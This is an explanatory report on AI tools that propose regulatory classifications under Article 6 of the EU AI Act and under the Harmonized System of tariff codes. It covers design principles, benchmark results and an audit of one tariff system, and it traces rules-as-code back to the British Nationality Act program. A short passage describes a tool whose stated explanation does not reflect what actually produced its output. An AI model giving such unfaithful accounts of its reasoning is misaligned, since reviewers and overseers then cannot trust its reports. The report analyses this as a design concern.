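# AI tools that propose regulatory classifications: human confirmation, reasoning chains, cited provisions, flagged gaps and the limits of what they may claim

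## What regulatory classification is and what the tools produce

Regulatory classification means assigning a product, system or activity to a legal category that determines which rules apply to it. A carpet needs a tariff code before a customs office can charge duty on it. A medical device needs a risk class before its maker knows which tests to run. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, an AI system needs a risk level, and two programs built on the same model can face very different requirements if one checks spelling and the other ranks job applicants.

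Companies have long relied on lawyers and customs brokers for regulatory classification. Software vendors now offer tools that suggest the category and often draft the paperwork. A tool's suggestion is a proposal until a person accepts it. A confirmation is the recorded act by which a responsible person accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. Two legal regimes illustrate what a proposal has to get right. Classification under Article 6 of the AI Act, which is new, depends largely on the maker's intended use, while classification under the Harmonized System of tariff codes, in force since 1988, depends mostly on what the goods are.

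### Article 6 of the AI Act

The Act divides duties mainly between the provider, who develops an AI system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. Gasiola's 2025 law-journal article *Rebuilding the pyramid* describes a two-step analysis that determines first whether the software meets the Act's definition of an AI system and then, if it does, which risk level it belongs to. The risk level determines which rules apply. A provider who classifies a system too low risks fines, and one who classifies it too high takes on work that the law doesn't require.

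Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a system is "high-risk". According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, write detailed technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment (the legally defined procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements) and register the system, and the deployer must assign competent people to oversee it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. A system can become high-risk in two ways.

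The product route, in Article 6(1), has two conditions that must both hold. First, the AI system is itself a product under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product. Second, that safety law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body examines the product before it goes on sale. An amendment of July 2026 narrowed both conditions. A component that serves only convenience, performance or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product no longer meets the second condition if it needs outside assessment solely for a reason such as radio interference that is harmless to health.

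The use route, in Article 6(2), relies on Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the particular uses listed in the annex count, so small facts decide the classification. For example, the list includes software that scores the creditworthiness of private individuals but not software that reads only the balance sheets of companies.

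A provider whose system is on the Annex III list may still escape the high-risk level under Article 6(3), if at least one of four exceptions applies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate each of them:

- Point (a) covers a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for. A system that ranks documents or marks them "less useful" makes a value judgement and falls outside.
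- Point (b) covers improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished decision. Software that returns a substantially different answer has replaced the work.
- Point (c) covers detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, such as oddities in a teacher's grading. The human assessment must already be complete, and a person must properly review the discrepancy before it changes anything.
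- Point (d) covers preparatory tasks. A system may hand a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions. If it recommends an outcome in the particular case, it loses the exception.

The Commission says all four exceptions should be read narrowly because they depart from rules that protect fundamental rights. It also denies them to a module that would qualify on its own if that module feeds a larger system, including a chain of AI agents, whose combined output materially influences decisions about individuals.

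It is somewhat unclear how the four conditions relate to the opening words of Article 6(3), which refer to systems that pose no "significant risk of harm". The Commission treats the conditions as exhaustive, with no separate test of risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) treats them more loosely, as indications that significant risk is absent, and notes that the Act gives no general criteria. A tool can apply the Commission's reading through four closed questions, but the looser reading would require it to weigh harms, which is far harder to automate.

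An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if one of the exceptions would otherwise apply. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as reliability, health or performance at work. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions. Point (c) might cover that function, but the system is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A customs system that assesses consignments from container numbers, routing and payment method does no profiling, because it evaluates goods.

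Annex III lists software that handles incoming job applications under employment. If the software only files each application under the vacancy it answers, point (a) probably applies, which leaves the system with almost no duties. If the vendor adds a suitability score for each applicant, the full set of duties applies. Scoring is a value judgement, so point (a) no longer covers the system, and the system also profiles applicants because the score evaluates them using personal data.

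Article 6(4) requires a provider who concludes that an Annex III system is not high-risk to document that assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and give the document to authorities on request. The European Commission expects the document to state the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exception the provider relies on and why it applies, and why the system does no profiling. Because the document is short and has a fixed structure, it is an obvious one for a tool to draft.

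The provider initially makes this judgement alone. Authorities can re-examine it later and impose penalties if they find that the provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Even so, Gasiola and colleagues see an incentive to choose a lighter class than is warranted, and use the term "risk hacking" for choosing a measurement method that yields the lighter class. The same incentive applies when a provider uses a classification tool, because the provider writes the tool's input description and can revise it until the tool proposes a lighter class.

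### Intended purpose, and the law as of December 2026

Classification under Article 6 depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, which Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* calls "generally the key criterion". For the use route, the European Commission calls it the only relevant determinant. Intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, as shown by its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation taken together. The Commission writes that a sentence in the terms of service forbidding high-risk uses does not exclude them from the intended purpose if the advertising promotes them. If a provider presents a system as good for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them.

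Having a person approve each output does not by itself change an Annex III system's purpose or classification, though the way people work with the system may help show that its task is merely preparatory. Article 14 separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

The practical difficulty for a tool is that the evidence is scattered. A user may enter "internal HR assistant" in a form for a product that is advertised on its website as a way to find the best candidates, and the website also counts as evidence for the classification.

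Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue these guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish the draft until 19 May. The consultation was due to close on 23 June but stayed open until 23 July. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but it appears not to have done so as of early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still use it as a starting point, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects.

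The dates, however, are settled. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those on the product route. Missing technical standards were a major reason for the delay. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

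The Omnibus also changed the registration of exempted systems, though less than the Commission had wanted. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, the law firm Taylor Wessing reports. The legislators kept registration but deleted two entries from the form: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and the list of member states where the system is available. The public database will therefore show which exception a provider relies on, but the reasons will be in the Article 6(4) document, which only authorities can request.

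The date of a tool's legal text therefore matters. For example, the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the 2024 wording, without the three paragraphs on safety components and outside assessment that the Omnibus inserted. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. A tool that uses the older text could quote Article 6 word for word and still misclassify an industrial robot's convenience feature.

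### The Harmonized System of tariff codes

The Harmonized System is a list of traded goods maintained by the World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body in Brussels. More than 200 countries and economies base their tariffs on it. The system has 21 sections and 97 chapters, including chapter 77, which is reserved for future use. Two digits identify a chapter, four a heading and six a subheading. For example, chapter 85 covers electrical machinery, heading 8510 covers electric shavers and hair clippers, and subheading 8510.10 covers the shavers. There are more than 5,000 subheadings, and countries add their own digits after the first six. The EU and the United States both use ten digits in total.

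Many sections and chapters begin with legal notes, which are as binding as the headings. An importer of a live dolphin might look in chapter 3, which covers fish, but a note to that chapter excludes such mammals, and the dolphin belongs in heading 0106 with other live animals. A tool that matches descriptions to headings by similarity alone will miss such exclusions, because the relevant note may be far from the heading and share few words with the product description.

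Six General Interpretive Rules govern the choice, and a classifier applies the first four in order.

1. The wording of the headings and the notes decides. Titles of sections and chapters are only for reference.
2. An incomplete or unassembled article counts as the complete one if it already has its essential character, and a heading for a material extends to mixtures of it.
3. If two or more headings still seem to fit, the most specific description wins. An electric shaver goes under shavers and not under household appliances with a motor. For mixtures, composite goods and retail sets that this does not settle, the component that gives the essential character decides. If that fails too, the classifier takes whichever of the candidate headings comes last in number.
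4. Goods that fit nowhere go with the goods they most resemble.
5. Fitted cases and ordinary packing normally follow their contents.
6. The same reasoning repeats among the subheadings, comparing only those at the same level.

Competent people disagree over Rule 3 because essential character may depend on bulk, weight, value or the role a component plays, and these can point to different classifications for a toy that dispenses sweets or a lamp with a built-in speaker. Other cases are clearer. The World Customs Organization's commentary classifies a boxed spaghetti dinner with dry pasta, a sachet of grated cheese and a small tin of tomato sauce as pasta, and few would object.

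Customs classification is in one respect easier for a tool than classifying AI systems. Someone can weigh the goods or send them to a laboratory, whereas an AI system's class depends on a purpose that its provider states and may revise. Importers can also ask the customs authority for a binding ruling in advance, which in the EU is normally valid for three years, and a tool's proposals can be checked against decades of such rulings. Almost nothing comparable exists for Article 6, which does not yet apply, and a provider in doubt can only put questions to the Commission's service desk or a national authority.

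### What a tool takes in and returns

A compliance checker takes a description of a system and returns its likely legal class or duties. The simplest kind is a questionnaire. DSE's *EU AI Act Risk Classifier*, which a US consultancy offers free, takes the user through a short series of questions and returns one of four tiers (prohibited, high, limited or minimal), with the obligations and the current status of the deadlines. Other tools use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. These can accept a free description or a whole product manual and, for customs, a photograph and a list of materials. They return a class or a code, usually with an explanation and references to the law, and sometimes with a draft Article 6(4) assessment or customs declaration entry.

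Sorting AI systems into four risk tiers is already a legal judgment. The tiers come from the pyramid on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and Gasiola argues that the pyramid distorts the Act. The "limited risk" tier consists of transparency duties that can apply alongside the other tiers, so a chatbot for screening candidates can be both high-risk and subject to those duties. The pyramid also has no place for an Annex III system that is exempt from high-risk classification under Article 6(3) but still requires a documented assessment and registration. A tool that must name exactly one tier will get such a system wrong, or at least omit some of the duties that apply, even if every earlier question was answered correctly. Gasiola instead proposes a binary decision diagram, a tree of yes-or-no questions in which each path ends in one defined set of rules.

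A more careful tool also stores the inputs, legal texts, software versions, outputs and human changes in an audit record, so that someone else can check or repeat the classification. Because the law can change, as it did in July 2026, a result is hard to check without the date of the legal text it is based on.

### Four design principles and three positions

Four principles are at issue in the design of these tools. A tool should show its reasoning chain, the sequence of facts, provisions and intermediate conclusions that supports its proposal. It should cite provisions, the numbered units of law such as articles, annex points and tariff notes, so that a reader can look them up. It should flag gaps, meaning missing facts, missing documents or unsettled legal points on which the classification depends. One such unsettled point is whether Article 6(3) contains a separate test of risk. If a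 gap is serious enough, the tool should abstain, which means that it does not propose a single class and refers the case to a person. Finally, the tool should not claim to certify anything, because a proposal does not replace a conformity assessment or give anyone the right to affix a CE mark, the sign by which a maker declares that a product meets EU requirements.

A tool can easily appear to satisfy the first two principles without doing so, and distinguishing correctness, groundedness and faithfulness helps to show why. Suppose a tool proposes "high-risk" for the recruitment software with the suitability score. The proposal is correct, since scoring applicants is on the Annex III list and amounts to profiling. If the tool cites the Annex III point on creditworthiness, the class is still correct, but the citation lacks groundedness because the provision does not support the statement attached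 to it. Now suppose the tool cites the right point and explains that the score amounts to profiling, but returns the same class and explanation after someone deletes the score from the description. The word "recruitment" may have determined the class all along. In that case the explanation lacks faithfulness, because it does not reflect what actually produced the output.

A classification can also be wrong when the tool reports its reasoning faithfully and quotes the law accurately. A tool could faithfully report that it relied on point (a) and accurately quote the exception for narrow procedural tasks, but still misclassify this software because it overlooked the profiling rule. A lawyer would not find this error by checking the quotation.

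There are broadly three positions on how to build and control such tools. The first is that a language model should read the material and propose a class, which a qualified person should confirm before anyone relies on it. The second is that the machine should only apply fixed rules, written in advance, to derive the class from facts that a person supplies. The third is that both approaches, especially the first, need safeguards that work even when the person confirming the class is not paying much attention, because people who review machine output tend to accept it without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias.

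## The case for a model that proposes and a person who confirms

Most of the work in a classification is reading. A customs broker goes through the product sheet for the facts that matter, finds the headings that might fit, reads the notes attached to each, rules out most of the headings and writes down why. Choosing between the two or three that remain may take a few minutes. Supporters of the first position want a language model to do everything up to that choice and a qualified person to make it.

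Customs involves the most reading. Traders file more than a billion customs declarations a year, according to a World Customs Organization figure cited in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) reports that the US tariff schedule alone runs to more than 17,000 pages, and that several postal operators suspended parcels to the United States in 2025 because they could not supply the codes and paperwork.

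Companies classify AI systems less often, but the people who do it have less practice. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners applying the AI Act's risk classes, found that several misread key terms and so chose the wrong class. Practitioners also needed to know the product laws in Annex I well enough to tell when an outside body must examine a product. A model with the text of those laws can at least show the user the right one.

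The argument for having a model propose and a person confirm is that checking a classification is easier than finding one. Without a proposal, an expert has to find one subheading among thousands and make sure that no note elsewhere excludes it. A good proposal reduces this to verifying a handful of facts and reading a few quoted notes. But the proposal must show the rejected alternatives, because a reviewer who sees only a single code and a fluent explanation has to repeat the search to find out whether a better code exists.

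### Six stages from a listing to three candidates

Zhang's team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese customs administration and a software company, published its system in May 2026. Engineers fixed the order of the steps in advance, and a language model fills in each one. In an agent, by contrast, the model plans its own steps and chooses which tools to use.

Before any product description arrives, software breaks the Chinese tariff into pieces and sorts the legal notes into clauses that admit goods to a chapter, send them elsewhere or set priorities within a chapter. It also links each heading to the notes that constrain it. When the tariff changes, usually once a year, only the affected chapters need to be processed again. After this preparation, a product description passes through six stages.

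1. **Attribute extraction.** The model turns the description into a fixed form with entries for material, shape and state of processing, function, intended use and distinguishing features.
2. **Retrieval.** Two searches run over the headings and notes, one matching words and the other matching meaning. Software merges the results into a list of about forty headings. The aim here is to miss nothing, so most of the forty are wrong.
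3. **Shortlisting.** The model scores the forty using only the text of the headings and keeps about ten.
4. **Ranking with the notes.** The section and chapter notes for the ten now enter the prompt, and the model may demote a strong-looking heading because of a single exclusion. It must then commit to a heading, giving arguments for and against and the interpretive rule it applied. Three headings go forward.
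5. **Subheading.** The model works down to six digits under Rule 6. If the description also settles the two further Chinese digits, it adds them. Otherwise it stops at six and flags the ambiguity.
6. **Final scoring.** The output is three candidate codes, each with a confidence score, points for and against, the rules applied and word-for-word quotations from the relevant notes.

Each stage leaves a record that a reviewer can open. If the model mistakes silicone for rubber in the first stage, the reviewer can see the error there instead of working backwards from a wrong code. Because the stages run in a fixed order, every product also goes through the same checks, and a relevant exclusion note is as likely to enter the prompt for the ten-thousandth listing as for the first.

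### The screen protector

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the stages with a real listing for a pack of fifty hydrogel phone films made of thermoplastic polyurethane, a kind of plastic. The first stage recorded the material, the form (a self-adhesive thin film) and the function (screen protection). It set aside "matte" and "anti-blue-ray" as marketing terms that don't affect the code. Retrieval returned three headings for plastics and one for phone parts.

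Heading 39.19 covers self-adhesive plates, sheets, film and other flat shapes of plastics, 39.20 covers other plastic sheets and film, and 39.26 covers plastic articles that fall under no other heading. The fourth stage loaded the notes to chapter 39, applied Rule 3 and selected 39.19 as the most specific description. Within that heading, subheading 3919.10 covers rolls no wider than 20 centimetres. The film is not in such rolls, so it falls under 3919.90.

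According to Zhang's team, a model that answers the same question in one prompt will often return 3926.90, "other articles of plastics". It identifies the material correctly but looks no further, because a screen protector looks like a finished plastic article and the catch-all seems to fit. Nothing in the prompt shows that chapter 39 ranks named forms ahead of the catch-all, and more reasoning does not help much if the relevant note is missing. The answer also looks plausible, since 3926.90 is a real code and the model can write a convincing paragraph to support it.

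The quoted listing does not mention adhesive. The first stage added that attribute, and the result depends on it, because without adhesive heading 39.19 would not apply and the choice would be between the other two. A reviewer who sees "self-adhesive" in the extracted attributes knows to ask the seller whether the product has adhesive. If the tool had returned only 3919.90, the reviewer would not have seen the assumption.

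The listing comes from published test data that gives 3926.90 as the correct answer. Human experts chose that code, which Zhang's team presents as the typical machine error. The example counts as a failure in the system's accuracy score.

### Why one prompt is not enough

Zhang's team did not run its own model with a single prompt, so it did not measure the one-prompt failure it describes. Wang, Tan and Chen (2026) measured it in *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification*, using DeepSeek V3.2 throughout and varying only how the model reached the answer.

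Their opening example is a plug-in hybrid car with a 2.5-litre petrol engine. A system that matches on the engine returns 8703.23, for cars with only a petrol engine. One that also takes the electric motor into account may return 8703.40, for hybrids that do not charge from outside. The right code is 8703.60, because the description says the battery charges from a wall outlet. Other cases in their hard set differ only by a number. For example, two hot-rolled stainless steel plates with nearly identical descriptions fall in different subheadings because one is 12 millimetres thick and the other 6.

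In the first condition, the model answered directly from the description. In the second, a search over the whole regulation supplied passages and candidate codes, and the model picked one of the codes. In the third, the model started at the top of the tariff and moved down one level at a time, with access only to the branches directly below its position and their notes, exclusions and definitions. On 370 hard tariff cases, the direct answer was right 17.9% of the time, the version with retrieved passages 31.4% and the step-by-step version 58.3%. On 370 simpler cases, the figures were 36.3%, 72.8% and 90.4%.

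Giving the model the text of the law helps a good deal, and having it search that text step by step helps further, though how much depends on the regulation. On a list of export-controlled goods, direct answers were right 3.2% of the time, retrieved passages raised this to 78.0%, and the step-by-step search added less than a percentage point. The search helps most where neighbouring categories sound alike.

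Wang and colleagues wrote the test cases themselves and revised or removed any with ambiguous descriptions or missing facts, so even the hard cases are tidier than a seller's listing. On the hard cases, their method was right 84.8% of the time at the first level, 73.0% at the second and 58.3% at the third. A mistake at an early level rules out the correct code, yet every later step can look reasonable. The Chinese system lowers this risk by carrying several headings forward.

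A model can also make the cruder mistake of inventing a code. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, tested small language models that a container terminal could run on its own computers. Without special training, the best of them scored 31.45% at six digits, and the models frequently returned codes that do not exist. A simple remedy is to store all valid codes as a tree and, after each digit, allow only digits that continue a real code. This eliminates invented codes, though the model can still choose the wrong real one.

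### Results on 632 products

The test data for the Chinese system come from *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of cases with known answers) of 632 listings from a large e-commerce platform. The Alibaba team had two tariff experts label each product independently, and a senior expert settled the disagreements. The labels follow the ten-digit US schedule, but the US and Chinese schedules share the first six digits, so those digits can also be used to test a Chinese system.

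With Qwen3.6-plus, a proprietary Alibaba model, the system's first-ranked code matched the label for 75.0% of products at four digits and 64.2% at six (top-1 accuracy). At least one of its three candidates matched for 91.5% of products at four digits and 78.3% at six (top-3 accuracy).

The difference between these figures matters when a person reviews the tool's output. The first-ranked heading was wrong for 158 products. For 104 of them, the labelled heading was still among the final candidates, and a reviewer comparing them could have chosen it. For the other 54, it was missing, usually because the initial search never found it. The reviewer would then have to notice that the right answer was not on the list, which is much harder. At six digits, the labelled code is missing from the list for more than one product in five.

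The team also ran the workflow on a smaller model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. Its first choice matched the larger model's on 84.2% of headings and 77.4% of six-digit codes. The team gives no separate accuracy score for the small model, but this agreement suggests that a customs office could run such a system on its own hardware without losing much accuracy.

### The audit of 226 disagreements

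The system's top-1 score was 64.2%, and its answer differed from the label on 226 products. Zhang and colleagues examined all of them. A second language model judged each case from the rule text, with instructions to ignore analogies with earlier cases. A person with customs training then confirmed or overrode its judgement.

| Verdict | Products |
|---|---|
| The system's code has better support in the rules | 96 |
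| The published label has better support | 34 |
| Professional classifiers could reasonably disagree | 83 |
| The listing or the label contains bad data | 13 |

The team concludes that the system's true accuracy at six digits is about 85.8% if the 96 and the 13 no longer count as errors, but the team's own counts give 81.5%. The system matched the label on 406 of 632 products, and adding 96 and 13 makes 515. A more generous figure of 96.2%, which also credits the 83 disputed cases, should be 94.6%.

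Even 81.5% is generous, because the developers audited their own system and the human reviewer started from a model's verdict, which has the same weaknesses as the arrangement under test. They reviewed only the products where the system and the label disagreed, so the correction could only raise the score. If the system and the label made the same mistake on any of the other 406 products, the audit would have missed it.

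Some of the printed examples are also hard to follow. For two of the five errors listed individually, the stated reason supports the code the system gave. One is a bicycle padlock, where the stated reason is that subheading 8301.10 names padlocks, and the other is a wire-mesh basket. The audit also treats a replacement carbon cartridge as a part of a filter but a replacement car filter element as a complete filtering apparatus.

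The audit implies that about 15% of all the labels are wrong, which conflicts with the benchmark's own quality check. Yang and colleagues had another senior expert relabel a tenth of the products, and that expert disagreed with 2% of the labels. The labelling experts may share a habit of using catch-all codes. In several of the printed cases, including the screen protector, a GPS collar for dogs and a knitted neck gaiter, the label is a catch-all code where the system chose a heading that names the product. Another possible explanation is that the auditors sided with the system too readily. An independent panel could settle this fairly cheaply, since the full record is available from the team on request.

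To show how models go wrong, Zhang's team opens with plastic filament for 3D printers, which a careless classifier puts under its polymer even though chapter 39 requires classification by form. The team's own system made this mistake, which is among the 34 errors they admit. They attribute it to the fourth stage, which did not convey strongly enough that form takes priority over material. A tool can have the correct rule in its database and still fail to apply it. A reviewer who knows plastics would probably catch this error in seconds.

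The 83 disputed cases may be the best argument for a human decision. The control board of a washing machine can be classified under electrical control panels or under washing machine parts, and precedents exist for both. Better models will not remove that choice, because the law leaves it open. Someone has to make it on behalf of the importer and defend it to customs, and a tool can do little more than set out both codes with the arguments for each.

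### Other tariff tests

Yang and colleagues tested fourteen models without tools and six agent frameworks on the same listings in 2025. The best result at ten digits was 46.8%, from a simple agent called SmolAgents running OpenAI's GPT-5 with product images and web search. Human experts reached 95.0%. Newer models probably do better than the ones tested.

Several side experiments support the diagnosis behind the six-stage design. Giving agents the experts' written decision rules barely changed their accuracy, and lowered that of SmolAgents from 46.8% to 43.8%. Prompting another agent to reason at length before its first search reduced its accuracy from 40.8% to 35.4%. Taking a majority vote over as many as sixteen attempts gained almost nothing. The right passage at the right moment seems to help the models more than general advice or extra reasoning. Search tools reduced the number of invented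 and outdated codes, so most of the remaining errors were real, current codes wrongly applied, which a reviewer cannot find by looking the code up.

*ATLAS* instead trains a model on past decisions. Its developers, at Flexify.AI, collected 18,731 rulings in which US customs had fixed the code for a product, and used most of them to further train Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. On 200 rulings held back for testing, the trained model got all ten digits right in 40.0% of cases, against 25.0% for GPT-5-Thinking. It got the first six digits right in 115 cases, against 111 for GPT-5-Thinking. Yuvraj and Devarakonda infer that large general models already know much of the international part of the tariff and that training on rulings helps mainly with the national digits. The trained model is also cheaper, at an estimated $0.70 per thousand classifications against $3.30 for GPT-5-Thinking.

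| System and date | Test | Four digits | Six digits | Ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with images, one prompt (2025) | HSCodeComp | 70.9% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| SmolAgents with GPT-5 and images (2025) | HSCodeComp | 72.1% | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| Six-stage workflow, Qwen3.6-plus (2026) | HSCodeComp | 75.0% | 64.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5-Thinking (2025) | US rulings | not reported | 55.5% | 25.0% |
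| ATLAS (2025) | US rulings | not reported | 57.5% | 40.0% |

Only rows with the same test are comparable. The US rulings are hard because importers tend to ask for a ruling when the code is in doubt. They may also be easier in one respect, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the product descriptions from the full text of each ruling, including the answer. A description may therefore already contain the facts that customs found decisive, which sellers rarely provide.

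On the e-commerce listings, the six-stage workflow scores about four points higher than GPT-5 with a single prompt at both levels, far less than the forty-point gain that Wang and colleagues measured on their hard cases. The underlying models differ, and doubtful labels may hide part of the workflow's gain, since a system that applies the notes strictly loses points wherever the labelling experts did not. But the evidence that staging makes a strong model much more accurate on messy listings is weak. Staging has a firmer advantage in giving the reviewer something to check.

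### Evidence on the AI Act

There is less evidence for the AI Act. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) built a set of 339 scenarios, of which 70 are prohibited, 86 high-risk, 84 limited-risk and 99 minimal-risk. Each scenario gives the company's role, the intended use, the type of system, the input data and the field. To show how the set works, the team tested a fairly simple system in which search software retrieves articles of the Act and mistral-small3.2, a mid-sized model from the French company Mistral, names the risk tier in one word.

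The team reports F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which are high only if both are high. For the high-risk tier, precision is the share of the system's "high-risk" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the truly high-risk scenarios that it finds. The system scored 0.87 for prohibited and 0.85 for high-risk scenarios, but only 0.65 for limited and 0.45 for minimal. It recognised 29% of the minimal-risk scenarios and put most of the others in the limited tier. Overstating the risk is the safer error, but a company that follows the advice takes on transparency duties that do not apply to it.

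The scores for the two upper tiers are less encouraging than they look because another language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the scenarios. The prompt asked for scenarios belonging to a given tier, and that tier became the correct answer. One of the prohibited examples is a platform that uses hidden audio to nudge shoppers into buying without their awareness, and no provider would describe its product that way. The benchmark therefore tests mainly whether one model can recognise the tier in scenarios that another wrote to fit it. It omits the difficult part of a real case, which is working out the intended purpose from scattered evidence.

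Some labels are also doubtful. Davvetas and colleagues themselves note that a system that manipulates social media to influence voters, which is labelled high-risk, may be prohibited. They define the limited tier partly by Article 10, although that article sets data requirements for high-risk systems. Their four tiers also follow the pyramid that Gasiola criticises. They call for validation by legal experts and rightly describe their own run as a demonstration.

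A one-word answer also goes against what the first position recommends. Zhang and colleagues expect their design to carry over to other fixed bodies of rules, such as export controls and drug schedules, and it would suit Article 6 too. A first stage could list each function described in a recruitment product's manual and website. Later stages could find the matching Annex III uses, load the four exceptions and the profiling rule, and return "high-risk" and "exempt under point (a)" as competing classifications, with arguments for each. The suitability score would then appear in the first record a reviewer opens.

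### What practitioners ask for

Potential users seem to want roughly this arrangement. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts and surveyed fifteen practitioners, mostly in large organisations, about language-model tools that check a project's requirements against the AI Act. That task is similar to classification because both require connecting facts about a system to provisions.

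Of the fifteen respondents, 80% would let such a tool draft and structure requirements, and 40% would let it map the Act's obligations to their documents. The most popular way of working, chosen by 53%, was a co-pilot whose output always needs human approval. Another 20% wanted suggestions only. When asked what would make them trust a tool, 67% picked human oversight, 60% picked faithful source citations, and 47% picked an audit log that nobody can alter. Many of these questions limited how many options respondents could choose, so the percentages show priorities. On a separate question, most agreed that they would need citations and an audit log before trusting the tool.

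Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their fifteen respondents, recruited through the researchers' own networks and online channels, cannot represent an industry. The responses also complicate the claim that reading is the slow part. Almost half of the respondents reported spending less than ten hours a month on mapping and checking legal obligations, although those who gave a forecast expected the load to grow once the Act applies in full. Many hoped that a tool would cut the time needed to reach a compliance baseline by 10% to 30%. The economic case depends on whether experts work faster with a proposal than without one, and neither the survey nor the tests of the Chinese system measured that.

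Most respondents would accept an error rate of no more than 10%. On the e-commerce listings, the first-ranked six-digit code differed from the label more than a third of the time, and even on the developers' reading of the audit, the system's error rate exceeded 10%. By this standard, the tools still need a person to check their results.

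## The case for fixed rules that decide on facts a person supplies

With fixed rules, lawyers and programmers write the law out in advance as questions or code, so the same facts always give the same result. A provider who enters the facts about recruitment software that produces a suitability score gets "high-risk" every time, and so does a competitor who enters the same facts.

Rules are also easier to inspect than a model's output. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, whereas a rule program can show the steps it ran. A lawyer can read the rules before anyone uses the tool and test them on cases with known answers. If an error turns up later, correcting one rule fixes it for every user. The Chinese tariff system misclassified filament for 3D printers even though the correct rule was in its database, whereas a program made of fixed rules applies every rule it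 contains.

### From the British Nationality Act to web questionnaires

The idea is much older than language models. In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules without legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986) that they chose this Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and too new to have any case law.

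Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. Somewhat simplified, the rule for the Act's opening clause is that a person acquires British citizenship at birth if

- the birth took place in the United Kingdom,
- it took place on or after 1 January 1983, when the Act came into force, and
- at least one parent was at that time a British citizen or settled in the country.

Prolog, a programming language based on logic, works through such rules backwards. To establish that Peter is a citizen, it finds a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each condition in turn from other rules, stored facts or a calculation. If these do not settle a condition, it prompts the user. In the published example, the user enters Peter's date of birth, his father's name and the father's status at the end of 1982. The user can type "why" at any prompt to see the rule that makes the question relevant,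 and "how" after the result to see the rules and facts behind it. The whole Act came to about 500 rules, and a version with about 150 ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

The Act does not define some of its terms, such as "good character". The program assumed that such a condition held and attached it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, describes this as bracketing the vague concept and leaving the user to confirm it. The reader can see which part of the result follows from the rules and which part still needs a person's judgement.

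Missing facts caused more trouble. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as a citizen unless someone shows the contrary. Prolog normally treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If the parents are unknown, it cannot prove that either was a citizen, so it concludes that neither was and denies the child citizenship, contrary to the Act. The team rewrote the rule so that it could deny citizenship only after the user had identified both parents. A classification tool also needs a default for when a user leaves a field blank, and the right default depends on the provision.

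The translation took much trial and error because later sections kept changing the meaning of earlier ones. For example, children born outside marriage can become legitimate if their parents marry later, so the rules had to attach a date to parenthood instead of treating it as a fixed fact. Sergot and colleagues point out that a programmer can prove a program matches its specification, but there is no comparable way to prove that a set of rules matches a statute.

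Other projects followed, most of them European. *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming* (Tiscornia, 1995) mentions Esplex, developed in Florence. Writing law in a form that computers can run is now called "rules as code", and it has its own programming languages, such as Catala. Some of its advocates want officials to write the code while they draft the law, since a program can expose a gap before the law takes effect. Home Office officials who had worked on the Nationality Act made a similar point when they saw the Imperial College program in January 1984.

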